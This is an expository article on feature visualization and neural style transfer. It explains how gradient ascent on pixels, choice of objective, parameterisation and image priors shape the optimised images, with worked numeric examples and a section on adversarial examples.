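# Feature Visualization and Neural Style Transfer: Optimising Images to Drive Neural Network Activations

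## How a trained network can guide changes to an image

Feature visualization and neural style transfer both make images using a recognition network, a neural network trained to classify or match images rather than produce them. In feature visualization, a researcher makes an image that strongly activates a chosen part of the network to see what that part responds to. Neural style transfer makes an image that combines the content of one picture, such as a photograph of a riverfront, with the style of another, such as a painting by Van Gogh. Both techniques keep the trained network fixed and change only the image. A program runs the image through the network, works out how each pixel would have to change to bring the network's response closer to a chosen goal, changes the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats.

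The network can guide changes to an image even though nobody trained it to draw. Networks trained to tell images apart contain much of the information needed to generate them, which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described as surprising in the Google blog post *Inceptionism*.

### What a convolutional network computes

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. An image of 32 by 32 pixels is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers, and one of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for recognition networks, is a list of 150,528.

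A convolutional network processes these numbers in a series of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. Its basic operation is to slide a filter, a small block of weights, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. Hacettepe University's lecture slides *Convolutional Neural Networks* give the example of a filter 5 pixels wide and 5 high on a 32 by 32 colour image. At each position, the network adds 75 products (5 × 5 × 3) and a constant called the bias to get a single number. The filter fits into 28 positions across and 28 down, so the output is a 28 by 28 grid.

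A filter's weights determine what it responds to. Course notes in MIT's *Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) use a simple one-dimensional edge detector with two weights, −1 and +1. On the row of pixels 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0, it produces 0 0 1 0 0 −1 1 −1 0 0. The output is zero where a pixel equals its left-hand neighbour, +1 where dark changes to bright, and −1 where bright changes to dark.

A neuron computes a filter's output at one position, and that number is its activation. The neurons in a layer that apply the same filter at different positions make up a channel, so a layer with twelve filters has twelve channels. "Unit" is a looser word for whatever part of the network is under study: a neuron, a channel, a class output, or a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of neurons.

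Networks also apply other operations between and after the filters. The ReLU, a common one, replaces negative activations with zero. Pooling shrinks each grid by summarising neighbouring values. Fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives all the numbers from the layer before, usually come last and compute one score per class. In an example from TU Delft (2022) course notes, twelve filters turn a 32 by 32 image into twelve grids of the same size, with padding around the border to keep them from shrinking. Pooling then reduces the grids to 16 by 16, and a fully connected layer converts them into ten class scores.

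Real networks stack many such layers, and the activations become more abstract with depth. The textbook chapter *Interpreting what ConvNets learn*, from Deep Learning with Python, describes a small network trained to separate cats from dogs. Its first layer turns a 180 by 180 photograph into 32 grids of 178 by 178, and its last convolutional layer produces 512 grids of 7 by 7. One first-layer channel appears to detect diagonal edges, while deeper channels can respond to whole objects. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) plotted the 256 channels in the fifth layer of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Channel 151 responded to the faces of people, cats and lions, although ImageNet has no class for faces.

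### Changing the pixels instead of the weights

Stanford's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* describes the whole network, however many layers it has, as "a single differentiable score function" from pixels to class scores. Differentiable means one can calculate how much the output would change if any number feeding into it changed slightly. Together, these sensitivities form the gradient, which the backpropagation algorithm computes in one backward pass through the layers.

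During training, a program runs the network on labelled images, measures its error with a loss function, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) pointed out that image optimisation closely resembles this procedure, except that it keeps the trained weights fixed and changes the input image.

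The loop runs as follows:

1. Choose a start image. This can be random noise, a plain grey field or an existing photograph.
2. Run the image forward through the network and record the activations.
3. Compute a score from those activations, for example the activation of one neuron or the average over a channel.
4. Run backpropagation to obtain the gradient of the score with respect to every pixel.
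5. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image, then return to step 2.

Each pass of gradient ascent replaces the image *x* with *x* + *η* ∂*a*/∂*x*, where *a*(*x*) is the score and *η* is the step size. When the score measures a distance that should shrink, as in style transfer, the program subtracts the gradient instead. The loop ends when the score passes a threshold, when it stops improving much, or after a fixed number of steps.

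The computation is modest. The code in *Deep Learning with Python* starts from a 200 by 200 image of near-grey random values and takes 30 steps, dividing the gradient by its length each time to keep the steps similar in size. For one channel in an early layer, this produces a pattern of horizontal lines that looks a little like water or fur. Fleuret's course handout *Optimizing inputs* starts from faint noise and takes 250 steps to raise a standard classifier's "paper towel" score. Both programs need only the trained network, not the training images.

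### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has just two pixels, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and a unit computes 2*x*₁ − *x*₂. The start image is (0.5, 0.5), which gives an activation of 0.5. Raising *x*₁ by a small amount raises the activation by twice that amount, while raising *x*₂ by a small amount lowers the activation by that amount, so the gradient is (2, −1). A step of size 0.1 along the gradient adds (0.2, −0.1) to the image, which becomes (0.7, 0.4) and gives an activation of 1.0.

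If pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, the run continues like this:

| Step | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

At step 3 the first pixel would have reached 1.1, so the program cuts it back to 1. The maximum activation is 2, at (1, 0). Without the limits there would be no maximum, and the activation would grow by 0.5 at every step. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, avoided this by fixing the length of the image vector. Under that rule the best input for a linear unit is proportional to its weights, which are (2, −1) here.

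Unlike this toy unit's gradient, a deep network's gradient depends on the current image. The program therefore has to recompute it at every step, and the climb may end at a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve even though better images exist.

The choice of objective, parameterisation and image prior determines what image the loop produces. The objective is the score, which was 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ above and in practice can be any differentiable function of the activations.

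The parameterisation is the set of numbers that the program adjusts and then converts into an image. These are often the pixel values, but they need not be. If the program instead adjusts the mean brightness *m* of the two pixels and the difference *d* between them, the same activation is *m* + 1.5*d*. Its gradient is (1, 1.5), and a step of 0.1 leads to *m* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.15. Converted back to pixels, that is (0.675, 0.525), so the second pixel has become brighter, whereas it became darker in the earlier run. The highest-scoring image is still (1, 0), but the first step changes the image in a different direction. This matters a good deal with a deep network because a different path can end at a different local maximum, as *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) explains.

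An image prior is any rule or model that favours images resembling natural ones. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so one simple prior subtracts a penalty for differences between neighbours. If the program maximises 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − (*x*₁ − *x*₂)², the best image within the limits becomes (1, 0.5). This image is smoother than the best one without the penalty, but its activation is 1.5 instead of 2.

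Such a prior is necessary because a classifier learns only to separate classes. Fleuret illustrates this with height. A three-metre-tall person would be far more likely to be a man than a two-metre-tall person would be, yet no man is three metres tall. An image that maximises the score for "banana" can be just as far from any real banana. Mordvintsev and colleagues tried maximising this score, starting from noise, and reported that it did not work very well until they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated.

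### Adversarial examples

The optimisation loop can fully achieve its objective and still produce an image that means nothing to a person. An adversarial example is an image that produces a strong network response through patterns people do not see as meaningful.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" for a narrower case. They took photographs that a network classified correctly and used optimisation to find changes, barely visible to people, that made the network label a variety of them "ostrich". When optimisation starts from noise instead of a photograph, it often produces an image that still looks like noise but that the network firmly assigns to some class. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, call these images "rubbish" or "fooling" examples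 and keep the word "adversarial" for altered photographs. Other papers, including *Feature Visualization* (2017), use "adversarial" for both, which makes sense here because the same gradient steps produce both.

The effectiveness of these changes depends more on their direction than their size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could barely read them, and the network still classified about half correctly. Adversarial changes with roughly a sixteenth of that noise's standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero. In Fleuret's demonstration, seven gradient steps changed a photograph of a Weimaraner, a breed of dog, by about 1 percent, and the network classified the result as a "sundial". Fleuret also generated 1,000 random images, each twice as far from the original as an adversarial image, and the label never changed.

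*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect mainly to networks' largely linear behaviour. In the two-pixel unit, moving each pixel by 0.01 in the direction that increases the activation adds only 0.03. A unit with the same alternating weights spread over 150,528 pixel values would gain about 2,260 from the same change to each value. If each value instead moved up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the activation would typically shift by about 6.

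Training does not seem to create the weakness. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that in convolutional networks with random weights, a single gradient step is very likely to flip a two-way classification. The step is tiny, on the order of the image's length as a vector divided by the square root of the number of input values. Their proof assumes a fixed number of layers, limits on how fast the layers widen, and smooth activation functions, which rules out the ordinary ReLU.

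Researchers still don't agree on why trained networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples in the particular ways they are. One recent proposal is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) suggest that superposition is at least one cause, because an attack can change a target feature by slightly changing many unrelated features that overlap with it. This would also explain why the changes look like noise. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) adds that networks trained to resist such attacks drop the features that small changes can easily disrupt, and so have fewer features to represent, but it still describes the origins of adversarial examples as an open research question.

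### Origins

Erhan and colleagues introduced the loop in June 2009 as activation maximization. Their networks had learned, without labels, from handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. For most units, nine different random starts led to roughly the same pattern. In December 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a convolutional classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, by their account for the first time. The technique reached a wide public in June 2015 with *Inceptionism*, in which the program could start from an ordinary photograph and strengthen whatever a chosen layer already responded to in it. Its code followed on July 1 under the name *DeepDream* (2015). That August, *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) presented neural style transfer. This method also began from noise and followed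 gradients through a fixed classifier, but it aimed to match the activations of a photograph and the correlations between channels in a painting.

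## Choosing which activation to maximise

In symbols, feature visualization looks for the image

*x*\* = argmax *a*(*x*),

where argmax means the image *x* at which the chosen activation *a*(*x*) is largest. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use this formula for convolutional networks and vision transformers alike. Gradient ascent usually finds only a local maximum, so real runs approximate *x*\* at best. The researcher's main decision is what to use as *a*.

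### From one neuron to a whole class

*Feature Visualization* lists five common targets:

| Target | Score to maximise | Typical image |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One activation, at one position in one channel | A pattern in one part of the image |
| Channel | The channel's average activation over all positions | A pattern that repeats across the image |
| Layer (DeepDream) | The sum of the squares of all the layer's activations | A mixture of patterns the layer already responds to |
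| Class score | The class's output before softmax | Parts and views of the object, often several at once |
| Class probability | The class's output after softmax | A similar subject, but usually a poorer image |

A neuron in a convolutional layer receives input from only part of the image. Its gradient is zero everywhere else, so maximising it produces a pattern in one place. A channel applies the same filter at every position, so maximising it tends to produce a repeating pattern. *Feature Visualization* used the channel objective for most of its pictures.

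Maximising a channel's average activation requires little code. The program in the tutorial *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code* runs an image through VGG19, an ImageNet classifier, up to a chosen layer. For a 256 by 256 image, that layer has 512 channels of 32 by 32 activations. The program starts from a random image and takes ten gradient steps to increase the average of the 1,024 activations in one channel. This takes about a minute on a laptop. The tutorial compares one result with the picture of the same channel in OpenAI Microscope, an online collection of feature visualizations. The two are not identical but clearly show the same feature.

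DeepDream maximises the sum of the squared activations in a layer. The gradient of *a*² is 2*a* times the gradient of *a*, so a neuron with an activation of 3 has thirty times the weight of one with an activation of 0.1. The resulting image gives an impression of the whole layer but reveals little about any particular unit.

Maximising class scores produces the most recognisable subjects. Zhu and Cangelosi did this in three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. In all four networks, the images for "ladybug" had red-and-black spots and those for "monarch butterfly" had orange-and-black wings. Images from the smallest network, MobileNet, tended to repeat the insect many times, while the transformer's were more diffuse. Simonyan and colleagues had also noticed that a single image can combine different aspects of a class's appearance.

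### Scores and probabilities

A classifier turns its class scores *S* into probabilities *P* with the softmax function:

*P*ₖ = exp(*S*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*S*ⱼ).

The denominator includes every class, so either raising the score for class *k* or lowering the other scores increases *P*ₖ. Suppose a network has only three classes, banana, lemon and corn, and an image scores 2 on each. Each probability is then one third. Raising the banana score to 5 lifts the banana probability to 0.91. Leaving the banana score at 2 and lowering the other two to −1 also lifts it to 0.91, although the image contains no more evidence of a banana than before.

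Simonyan and colleagues maximised scores for this reason. They also tried maximising probabilities but found the results visually unimpressive. Following the gradient of the logarithm of *P*ₖ raises the target's score with weight 1 − *P*ₖ and lowers every other score with a weight equal to that class's probability. At the start of the banana example, the weights are 2/3 for raising banana and 1/3 each for lowering lemon and corn, so lowering the other scores gets as much total weight as raising banana's.

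*Feature Visualization* offers a competing explanation, that softmax is harder to optimise through. The derivative of *P*ₖ with respect to its own score is *P*ₖ(1 − *P*ₖ). If a network with 1,000 classes gives the target a probability of 0.001, this derivative is also about 0.001, so the gradient is tiny. Taking the logarithm removes this problem, because the derivative becomes 0.999. Yet *Feature Visualization* reports that, in practice, maximising the logarithm worked no better than maximising the raw probability.

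That result seems to be only weak evidence against the competing explanation, because the gradients of *P*ₖ and its logarithm differ only in length, and the optimiser they normally used largely evens out such differences. Nobody seems to have settled the question. Most people maximise the score, though *Feature Visualization* notes that maximising probabilities works well with a strong learned image prior.

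### Units that give no gradient

A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which can prevent the optimisation from starting. For example, the image (0.1, 0.3) gives the unit ReLU(2*x*₁ − *x*₂) an input of −0.1, so the activation is 0. A slight change to either pixel leaves the activation at 0, so the gradient is (0, 0) and the image never changes.

One remedy for a zero gradient is to maximise the ReLU's input instead of its output. The input's gradient is (2, −1), and one step of size 0.1 leads to (0.3, 0.2), where the ReLU's input is 0.4 and the unit is active. Another remedy is to start again from different noise, or from a photograph that already activates the unit. The problem occurs less often when maximising a whole channel, because one active position is enough to supply a gradient. Class scores avoid it at the last layer because that layer normally has no ReLU after it.

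### Targets in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a vector. Its attention layers pass information between patches, and its feed-forward layers process each patch's vector separately. The same entry in every patch's vector is a close equivalent of a channel, although no filters slide across the image. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, maximised the sum of that entry over all patches.

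The clarity of the images depended heavily on which vector Ghiasi and colleagues took the entry from. In ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, each patch has a vector of 768 numbers, which the feed-forward layer expands to 3,072 and then compresses again. They first tried the keys, queries and values, the vectors that attention uses to decide what passes between patches, but got high-frequency noise in both early and deep layers. The 3,072 expanded activations gave much clearer images, with textures in early layers and whole objects in late ones, and the method also worked on many other transformer designs. They hypothesise, plausibly, that the network packs too many concepts into 768 numbers for any one number to have a clear meaning. Zhu and Cangelosi later obtained clear dots and stripes from entries in the 768-number vectors that pass between the first layers of the same model.

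The image that maximises a neuron's activation can also change during a computation. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) maximised the activations of three feed-forward neurons in a transformer that applies one block of layers twelve times in a row. At successive steps, the images changed from simple repeating textures to more structured patterns. For such a network, the objective has to specify a step as well as a neuron.

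### Directions and combinations of units

A target can also be a direction in activation space. If *h*(*x*) is the vector of a layer's activations and *v* lists the direction's weights, the score to maximise is the weighted sum *v* · *h*(*x*). A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

The simplest way to combine units is to maximise the sum of their activations. *Feature Visualization* added a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics and obtained a black-and-white mosaic. To interpolate between two units, a program maximises (1 − *t*)*a*₁ + *t* *a*₂ for several values of *t* between 0 and 1. The images shift gradually from one unit's pattern to the other's. An extra term that encourages similar activations in lower layers helps keep the objects lined up from one image to the next.

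A sum of activations can be large even when only one of the units is active. To address this, Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, multiplied the weighted sum by the fourth power of the cosine of the angle between the actual activations and the target direction. For example, if the target is equal activation of two units, activations of (4, 0) and (2, 2) both have a weighted sum of 2.83. The cosine is 0.71 for (4, 0) and 1 for (2, 2), so the multiplication lowers the first score to 0.71 and leaves the second at 2.83.

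They used this objective to find which combinations of activations are possible for pairs of neurons in the classifier InceptionV1, trying 60 directions per pair with five random starts each. In one early layer, the pair with the most strongly opposed responses to photographs detected stripes of opposite orientations, and optimisation had great difficulty activating both neurons at once. It could activate other pairs together even though their responses to photographs were also opposed. Of two further pairs whose responses to photographs were uncorrelated, one could have both activations high, while in the other, more of one activation always meant less of the other. Correlations on photographs would not have revealed these differences, although five failed runs do not prove that a combination is impossible.

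### Are single neurons special?

Any direction in activation space can be a target, and Szegedy and colleagues found no reason to give single neurons priority. They collected the held-out images that most activated single neurons and those that most activated random directions, in both a digit classifier and AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The two sets of images looked equally meaningful.

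Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this visual judgement with a count. They compared the image regions where each unit was most active with regions that people had labelled with 1,197 visual concepts, and called a unit a detector for a concept if the overlap was large enough. They randomly rotated the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, although the rotation destroyed no information, since a later layer could undo it exactly. The follow-up *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) found a significant drop in both networks it tested.

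These findings can be reconciled, because a set of similar images can seem meaningful without matching any concept on a fixed list. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses concepts absent from their labels. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do, which fits both results. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found a similar pattern by switching units off. Single units mattered more to particular classes than random directions did, but the two differed little in their importance for overall accuracy. Neurons are therefore a reasonable place to start, though not the only meaningful targets.

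The main argument against stopping there is that many neurons respond to unrelated things. One neuron in *Feature Visualization* responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and a single optimised image of one can mislead in two ways. Suppose a unit outputs the larger of two responses, one from a cat detector and one from a car detector. Gradient ascent will increase whichever response is larger at the start, and the finished image will show no sign of the other. If the unit adds the two responses instead, the best image may be a blend of cat and car that resembles no real object. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) describes both outcomes. Optimising several images together, with a term that rewards differences between them, can reveal that a neuron responds to several things, but it does not separate those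 responses.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons. When a network represents more features than it has neurons, some features must share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats features as directions in activation space. Since about 2023, researchers have mostly used sparse autoencoders to find these directions.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder converts an activation vector into a list of numbers, usually longer than the vector, and its decoder rebuilds the vector as a sum of learned directions weighted by those numbers. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild the vector accurately while keeping most of the numbers at or near zero. Each number is the activation of one "feature", and researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept. For vision transformers,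 the training data can be the activation vectors of individual image patches, as in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

To visualise a feature, a program runs the image through the vision network and then the encoder, and sends the gradient back through both to the pixels. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) did this for ResNet-18, a convolutional network adapted to ten classes of photographs. The autoencoder worked on the 512 numbers just before the final classification layer. For a feature associated with golf balls, the image developed from noise into circular shapes and then into objects with a golf ball's dimpled texture. Flovik's encoder is linear, so each feature is a direction plus a constant. Many other autoencoders set all but the largest features to zero, and a feature at zero gives no gradient, like an inactive ReLU.

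There is fairly good evidence that such features are clearer than neurons in transformers. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), raters judged 640 randomly chosen features and neurons per layer without knowing which were which. They found the features more interpretable in every layer, and 16 people from outside the field agreed. However, the raters saw the photographs and patches that most activated each unit, not optimised images.

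Optimised images of these features can still be hard to interpret. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 100 features extracted from the vision model DINOv3 with a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. Four people rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. Images made with MACO, an activation maximisation method that keeps each spatial frequency at its strength in natural photographs, averaged 1.92. Zhou and colleagues' own method, which uses the feature's gradient to steer a diffusion model, averaged 2.92 at a similar activation. The panel was small, but the gap suggests that choosing a better activation to maximise does not make up for a weak image prior.

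Choosing a good autoencoder is also difficult. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe what each feature responded to, then use the description to predict the feature's activations on other images. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, the accuracy of these predictions did not correlate strongly with any standard measure of autoencoder quality, such as sparsity or reconstruction accuracy. The sparsest or most accurate autoencoder therefore may not supply the clearest features to maximise.

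### Searching a dataset instead

A simpler way to find out what activates a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. These images are real, so they cannot be adversarial noise made by the optimiser. They also tend to be varied, and a researcher can look at images that activate the unit moderately as well as those that activate it strongly. Optimisation normally gives one extreme example, possibly a superstimulus that activates the unit more strongly than any natural image. Ghiasi and colleagues cite evidence that natural images may be more informative than optimised ones.

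But a search can find only images in the collection, which may not include a rare combination of features. Zhou and colleagues also show mathematically that for rare features, the images above a fixed activation cut-off tend to have activations just above it, so a slightly different cut-off can select quite different examples. In a two-dimensional simulation, a small change in the target activation shifted the selected distribution 1.3 to 2.2 times as far with a fixed cut-off as with a method that weights every image smoothly by its activation.

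The more basic weakness is that photographs contain many things at once, and the unit may respond to only one of them. In one of Ghiasi and colleagues' examples, the photograph that most activated a transformer unit showed a lizard on a gravel road. From the photograph alone, one could easily mistake the unit for a lizard detector. The optimised image looked like gravel, and a map of the unit's activations across the photograph was bright on the road and dark on the lizard.

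Dataset examples can correct the impression given by an optimised image in the same way. For one neuron in *Feature Visualization*, the optimised image had eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Further optimised images without eyes suggested that the neuron mostly responds to fur. The dataset examples broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

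## Keeping the optimised image free of noise

Following the pixel gradient alone usually produces an image full of speckle and fine stripes, whichever activation is the target. This noise is high-frequency, meaning that it changes from dark to bright and back within a few pixels, whereas a broad shadow is low-frequency. According to *Feature Visualization*, tuning the step size does not remove the noise. With enough steps, some of what the unit detects appears, but the noise still dominates.

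### Where the noise comes from

Part of the noise comes from the way convolutional networks shrink their grids. A strided convolution moves its filter more than one pixel at a time. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with a 2×2 filter whose weights are 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and −1 in the bottom row. The filter moves in steps of two pixels, so the network multiplies each pixel by only one of the four weights. If the objective is the sum of all the outputs, that weight is the pixel's gradient. One pixel in every block of four therefore gets a gradient of −1 and the other three get +1, whatever the image shows. If the filter moved one pixel at a time, the network would multiply every pixel away from the border by all four weights, and each of those pixels would have a gradient of 2, the sum of the weights.

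The ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 classifiers are a more extreme case because some of their filters cover a single pixel and move two pixels at a time. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that such a filter reads only a quarter of the positions in its input, so the rest receive no gradient through it.

Max-pooling has a similar effect. It keeps the largest value in each small window, and backpropagation sends the whole gradient to the position that value came from, whereas average pooling spreads the gradient evenly over the window. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the share of high frequencies in the gradient at each layer of a ResNet-50. The share jumped at each max-pooling operation and was clearly lower when they used average pooling instead. An untrained ResNet-50 showed much the same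 pattern, so the jumps come from the architecture rather than from training.

Muzellec and colleagues also removed the high frequencies from the gradient and used what was left to predict how small changes to an image would affect the output. The predictions were almost as good as with the full gradient, so filtering seems to lose little useful information.

The architecture probably does not fully explain the noise. *Feature Visualization* states that its authors did not fully understand why the patterns form. Vision transformers have no max-pooling and, according to Muzellec and colleagues, have smoother gradients, yet their optimised images can also be very noisy. Another reason is that classification depends little on the fine statistics of photographs, so a classifier may discard them, as Mahendran and Vedaldi note in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014).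 Images with quite unnatural detail can then produce the same activations as natural ones.

One of Herdt and colleagues' methods repairs the gradient inside the network by averaging four copies of it at each strided convolution, shifted by zero or one pixel in each direction. In the example above, every pixel would then receive (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5. They developed the method for saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that matter to a prediction. Most feature visualization methods leave the network unchanged and instead restrict the image or the optimisation steps, which is known as regularisation.

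### Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels

The smoothness penalty from the two-pixel example extends directly to whole images. The program maximises *a*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*), where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Mahendran and Vedaldi used a version of total variation:

*R*(*x*) = Σ [(*x*ᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − *x*ᵢ,ⱼ)² + (*x*ᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − *x*ᵢ,ⱼ)²]^(*β*/2).

The sum runs over all pixels, and a colour image has one such sum for each colour. Ordinary total variation has *β* = 1.

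The exponent *β* determines how heavily sharp edges are penalised relative to gradual slopes. Suppose a row of pixels rises from 0 to 1. With *β* = 1, the penalty is 1 whether the rise is a single jump or ten steps of 0.1. With *β* = 2, the penalty is still 1 for the jump but only 0.1 in total for the ten steps, so it favours a gradual slope over a sharp edge.

When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed images from a network's activations with *β* = 1, they got isolated spikes at the positions where the network sampled the image. Total variation penalises a sharp change only slightly if its boundary is short, as it is around a single pixel. Setting *β* to 2 removed the spikes but washed out the image. Even so, *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) obtained fairly good results with total variation as the only regulariser, running 100 smoothing steps for every step that increased the activation.

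Blurring the image slightly after each step has much the same effect, because a blur shrinks high frequencies more than low ones, but it also weakens real edges. A bilateral filter, which mostly averages neighbouring pixels of similar value, preserves edges better, though *Feature Visualization* describes this as only a slight improvement. These penalties still supplement other methods. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualises features inside diffusion models, applies a total variation penalty to the compressed representation that the model decodes into an image.

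### Random shifts, rotations and scalings

Transformation robustness means requiring an image to activate the unit even after small random changes. At each step, the program randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image before running it through the network. Over many steps, it maximises the average activation over these transformations.

The strided filter from the earlier example shows why random shifts reduce noise. If pixel values can range from −1 to 1, the image that maximises the output repeats the filter's own pattern of 1, 1, 1 and −1 in every block, which makes each output 4. Shifting this image by one pixel horizontally, vertically or both makes the products cancel, so each output is 0 and the average over the four alignments is 1. A plain image of ones gives 2 in every alignment. The noisy pattern therefore scores higher than the plain image without random shifts, but lower on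 average with them.

Rotation and scaling do the same to patterns that depend on an exact angle or size. Their effect grows with distance from the centre of the image. At 100 pixels from the centre, a 5-degree rotation moves a pixel by almost 9 pixels, and a 5 percent enlargement moves it by 5.

Even small transformations help considerably. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) found that random shifts gave larger and crisper structures in images for AlexNet's "tree frog" class. However, the optimised image then cannot show anything that depends on exact position, angle or scale. If a unit detects lines at one precise angle, for example, random rotations will obscure that angle. Transformations also lower the maximum activation. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel,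 Boissin and colleagues, 2023) removed them from a standard method, and the average class score rose from 3.2 to 12.4, but the images became less like real photographs on both of the paper's measures of realism.

### Decorrelating the colours

The red, green and blue values of a photograph tend to rise and fall together, because most differences between pixels are differences in brightness. A program that adjusts the three values separately can easily break this pattern and produce garish colour contrasts.

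*Feature Visualization* measured the correlations between colour channels in the training images and built them into the parameterisation. If *C* is the covariance matrix of the channels, a Cholesky decomposition finds a matrix *L* such that *C* = *LL*ᵀ. The program optimises three numbers *u* at each pixel and converts them into colours by computing *Lu*. When the gradient with respect to the colours is *g*, a plain gradient step on *u* changes the colours in proportion to *Cg*.

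Suppose there are only two colours, red and green, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9. If the gradient is (1, 1), which makes the pixel brighter, the colours change in proportion to (1.9, 1.9). If it is (1, −1), which makes the pixel redder and less green, they change in proportion to (0.1, −0.1). Brightness therefore changes 19 times as fast as the contrast between red and green. Strong contrasts remain possible, but if a unit responds to an unusual one, the optimisation will need more steps to produce it.

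### Optimising Fourier coefficients

A Fourier transform can also remove correlations across space. It rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each with a spatial frequency *f*, the number of times the wave repeats across the image. Each wave has a complex coefficient *c*, which records its magnitude and its phase, or position. In natural images, the magnitude is roughly proportional to 1/*f*. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, but the Fourier coefficients are uncorrelated as long as the correlations between pixels are the same everywhere in the image.

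In the Fourier parameterisation, the program optimises a number *z* for each wave and sets the wave's coefficient to *c* = *z*/*f*, where *f* is its frequency. Equal values of *z* then give an image with roughly natural proportions of coarse and fine detail. The average brightness has a frequency of zero, so it needs a separate scale.

This scaling slows the growth of high frequencies. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to *z* is 1/*f* times the gradient with respect to *c*. A plain gradient step therefore changes *z* by

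Δ*z* = *η* (1/*f*) ∂*a*/∂*c*.

Converting *z* back into *c* divides by *f* again:

Δ*c* = Δ*z*/*f* = (*η*/*f*²) ∂*a*/∂*c*.

For equal gradients, the coefficient at frequency 32 moves 32², or 1,024, times less than the one at frequency 1.

In practice most programs use Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. Each *z* value then moves by roughly *η* per step, whatever its gradient, and *c* moves by roughly *η*/*f*, so the coefficient at frequency 32 moves about 32 times less than the one at frequency 1. If the gradient is noisy and 100 times as strong at frequency 32 as at frequency 1, plain gradient steps move the higher-frequency coefficient only about 10 times less, while Adam still moves it about 32 times less.

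A program can get a similar effect by keeping the pixels as the parameters and changing the gradient. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* takes the Fourier transform of the gradient, divides each component by its frequency and transforms the result back. *Note on Feature Visualization* (2019) splits the gradient into bands of coarse and fine detail and normalises each band. Transforming the gradient before taking a step is called preconditioning, and it is mathematically equivalent to taking an ordinary gradient step in a different parameterisation.

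### Why the result changes when the objective does not

The Fourier parameterisation can represent every image that pixels can, so the maxima are the same. But gradient ascent takes a different path, as in the two-pixel example. The starting points that lead to a given local maximum form its basin of attraction, and *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* explains that changing the parameterisation changes the sizes of these basins.

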